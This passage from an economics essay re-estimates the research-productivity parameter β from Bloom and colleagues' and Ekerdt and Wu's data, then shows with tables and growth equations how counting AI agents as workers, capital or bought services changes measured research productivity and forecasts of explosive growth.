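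Bloom and colleagues' wage deflator doesn't correct for the decline, because average pay falls with average ability relative to the price of a fixed amount of skill. Their measure of research effort is therefore closer to the number of researchers than to the amount of ability they supply. Removing a decline of 1.2 per cent a year lowers β to

3.1 × (5.1 − 1.2)/5.1 = 2.4

where 5.1 per cent is the annual fall in research productivity in their data. This is close to the 2.5 from Bloom and colleagues' own wage adjustment. It assumes that ability declined at the same rate before 1960, for which Ekerdt and Wu have no estimate.

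Ekerdt and Wu use their own count of researchers and get a β of 0.93, compared with 1.72 before the correction. They assume that the number of researchers grew 2.6 per cent a year, but a sixfold rise over 57 years works out at 3.1 per cent. The table shows how much this matters. Its last column measures technology in units of long-run output per person. On that scale, the threshold for explosive growth is one if capital does the research. λ is one throughout.

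| Measure of research input | β before correction | β after correction | Corrected β, output scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spending, as in Bloom and colleagues | 3.1 | 2.4 | 1.5 |
| Researchers, growing 3.1% a year | 2.1 | 1.3 | 0.8 |
| Researchers, growing 2.6% a year | 1.7 | 0.9 | 0.6 |

Fully automated research would produce explosive growth with either count of researchers, but not with the spending series. The spending series is probably the better guide, because research also uses laboratories, equipment and computing. If these inputs were a third of research costs and grew 8 per cent a year, adding them to Ekerdt and Wu's count would bring the corrected β back to about 2.4. But the margin would still be smaller than with the original 3.1. If official figures also understated TFP growth by half a percentage point a year, a β of 1.5 on the output scale would fall to about 1.1.

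Research productivity could also fall for reasons other than harder ideas or less able researchers. *Is Our Research Productivity In Decline?* (2022) notes that some researchers blame politicised science and rigid hierarchies, though few have studied how much these matter. Any such cause would also make economists' estimates of β too high.

The corrected β is the relevant one for machine research. An AI company can add researchers by running more copies of its best system, so expansion doesn't lower their average ability. The copies may still duplicate each other's work, but this would reduce λ rather than raise β.

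### Counting AI agents as research input

Once AI agents do part of the research, economists have to decide how to include them in R. Suppose a laboratory with 100 researchers adds agents that do as much work as another 100, and the flow of ideas doubles. Running the agents on the laboratory's own chips costs the same each year as employing ten researchers, while an outside supplier would charge the cost of employing twenty.

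| How economists count the agents | Research input R | Change in ideas per unit of R |
|---|---|---|
| Not at all | 100 | +100% |
| As workers, by the work they do | 200 | 0% |
| As capital, at annual cost | 110 | +82% |
| As bought services, at the supplier's price | 120 | +67% |

The laboratory produces the same ideas in every row, so a report that AI has doubled research productivity and a report that AI has not changed it could both describe this laboratory.

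The choice also changes the estimate of β, but it doesn't alter the feedback. Take a laboratory that is fully automated and spends a constant amount M on agents each year. Better technology makes the agents more productive, so each dollar buys research work in proportion to A. If economists count the work, research input is R = cAM, and the growth equation becomes

g = δ (cAM)^λ A^(−β)

As before, growth accelerates if λ is greater than β. If they count the money instead, research input is just M, and the same equation reads

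g = δ c^λ M^λ A^(−(β − λ))

An economist who fitted this version to data would estimate β − λ rather than the true β. With constant spending, growth accelerates if this estimate is negative, which is again the condition that λ exceeds β. For example, if λ is one and the true β is 2.4, the spending-based estimate is 1.4, and growth slows down by either measure.

Combining the two leads to mistakes. A forecaster who used the spending-based figure of 1.4 and then assumed that research input grows in proportion to A would count the improvement in agents twice. If the true β were 1.5, the spending-based figure would be 0.5, and the forecaster would predict an explosion that the correct equation rules out.

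A practical advantage of counting spending is that companies know what they spend on agents but have no agreed unit for the work agents do. If a fully automated laboratory on a fixed budget improved its technology at an ever faster percentage rate, that would be direct evidence of explosive feedback. The same acceleration in a laboratory that still employs people would be weaker evidence, because it could come from AI taking over human tasks, in which case it could stop when none are left.
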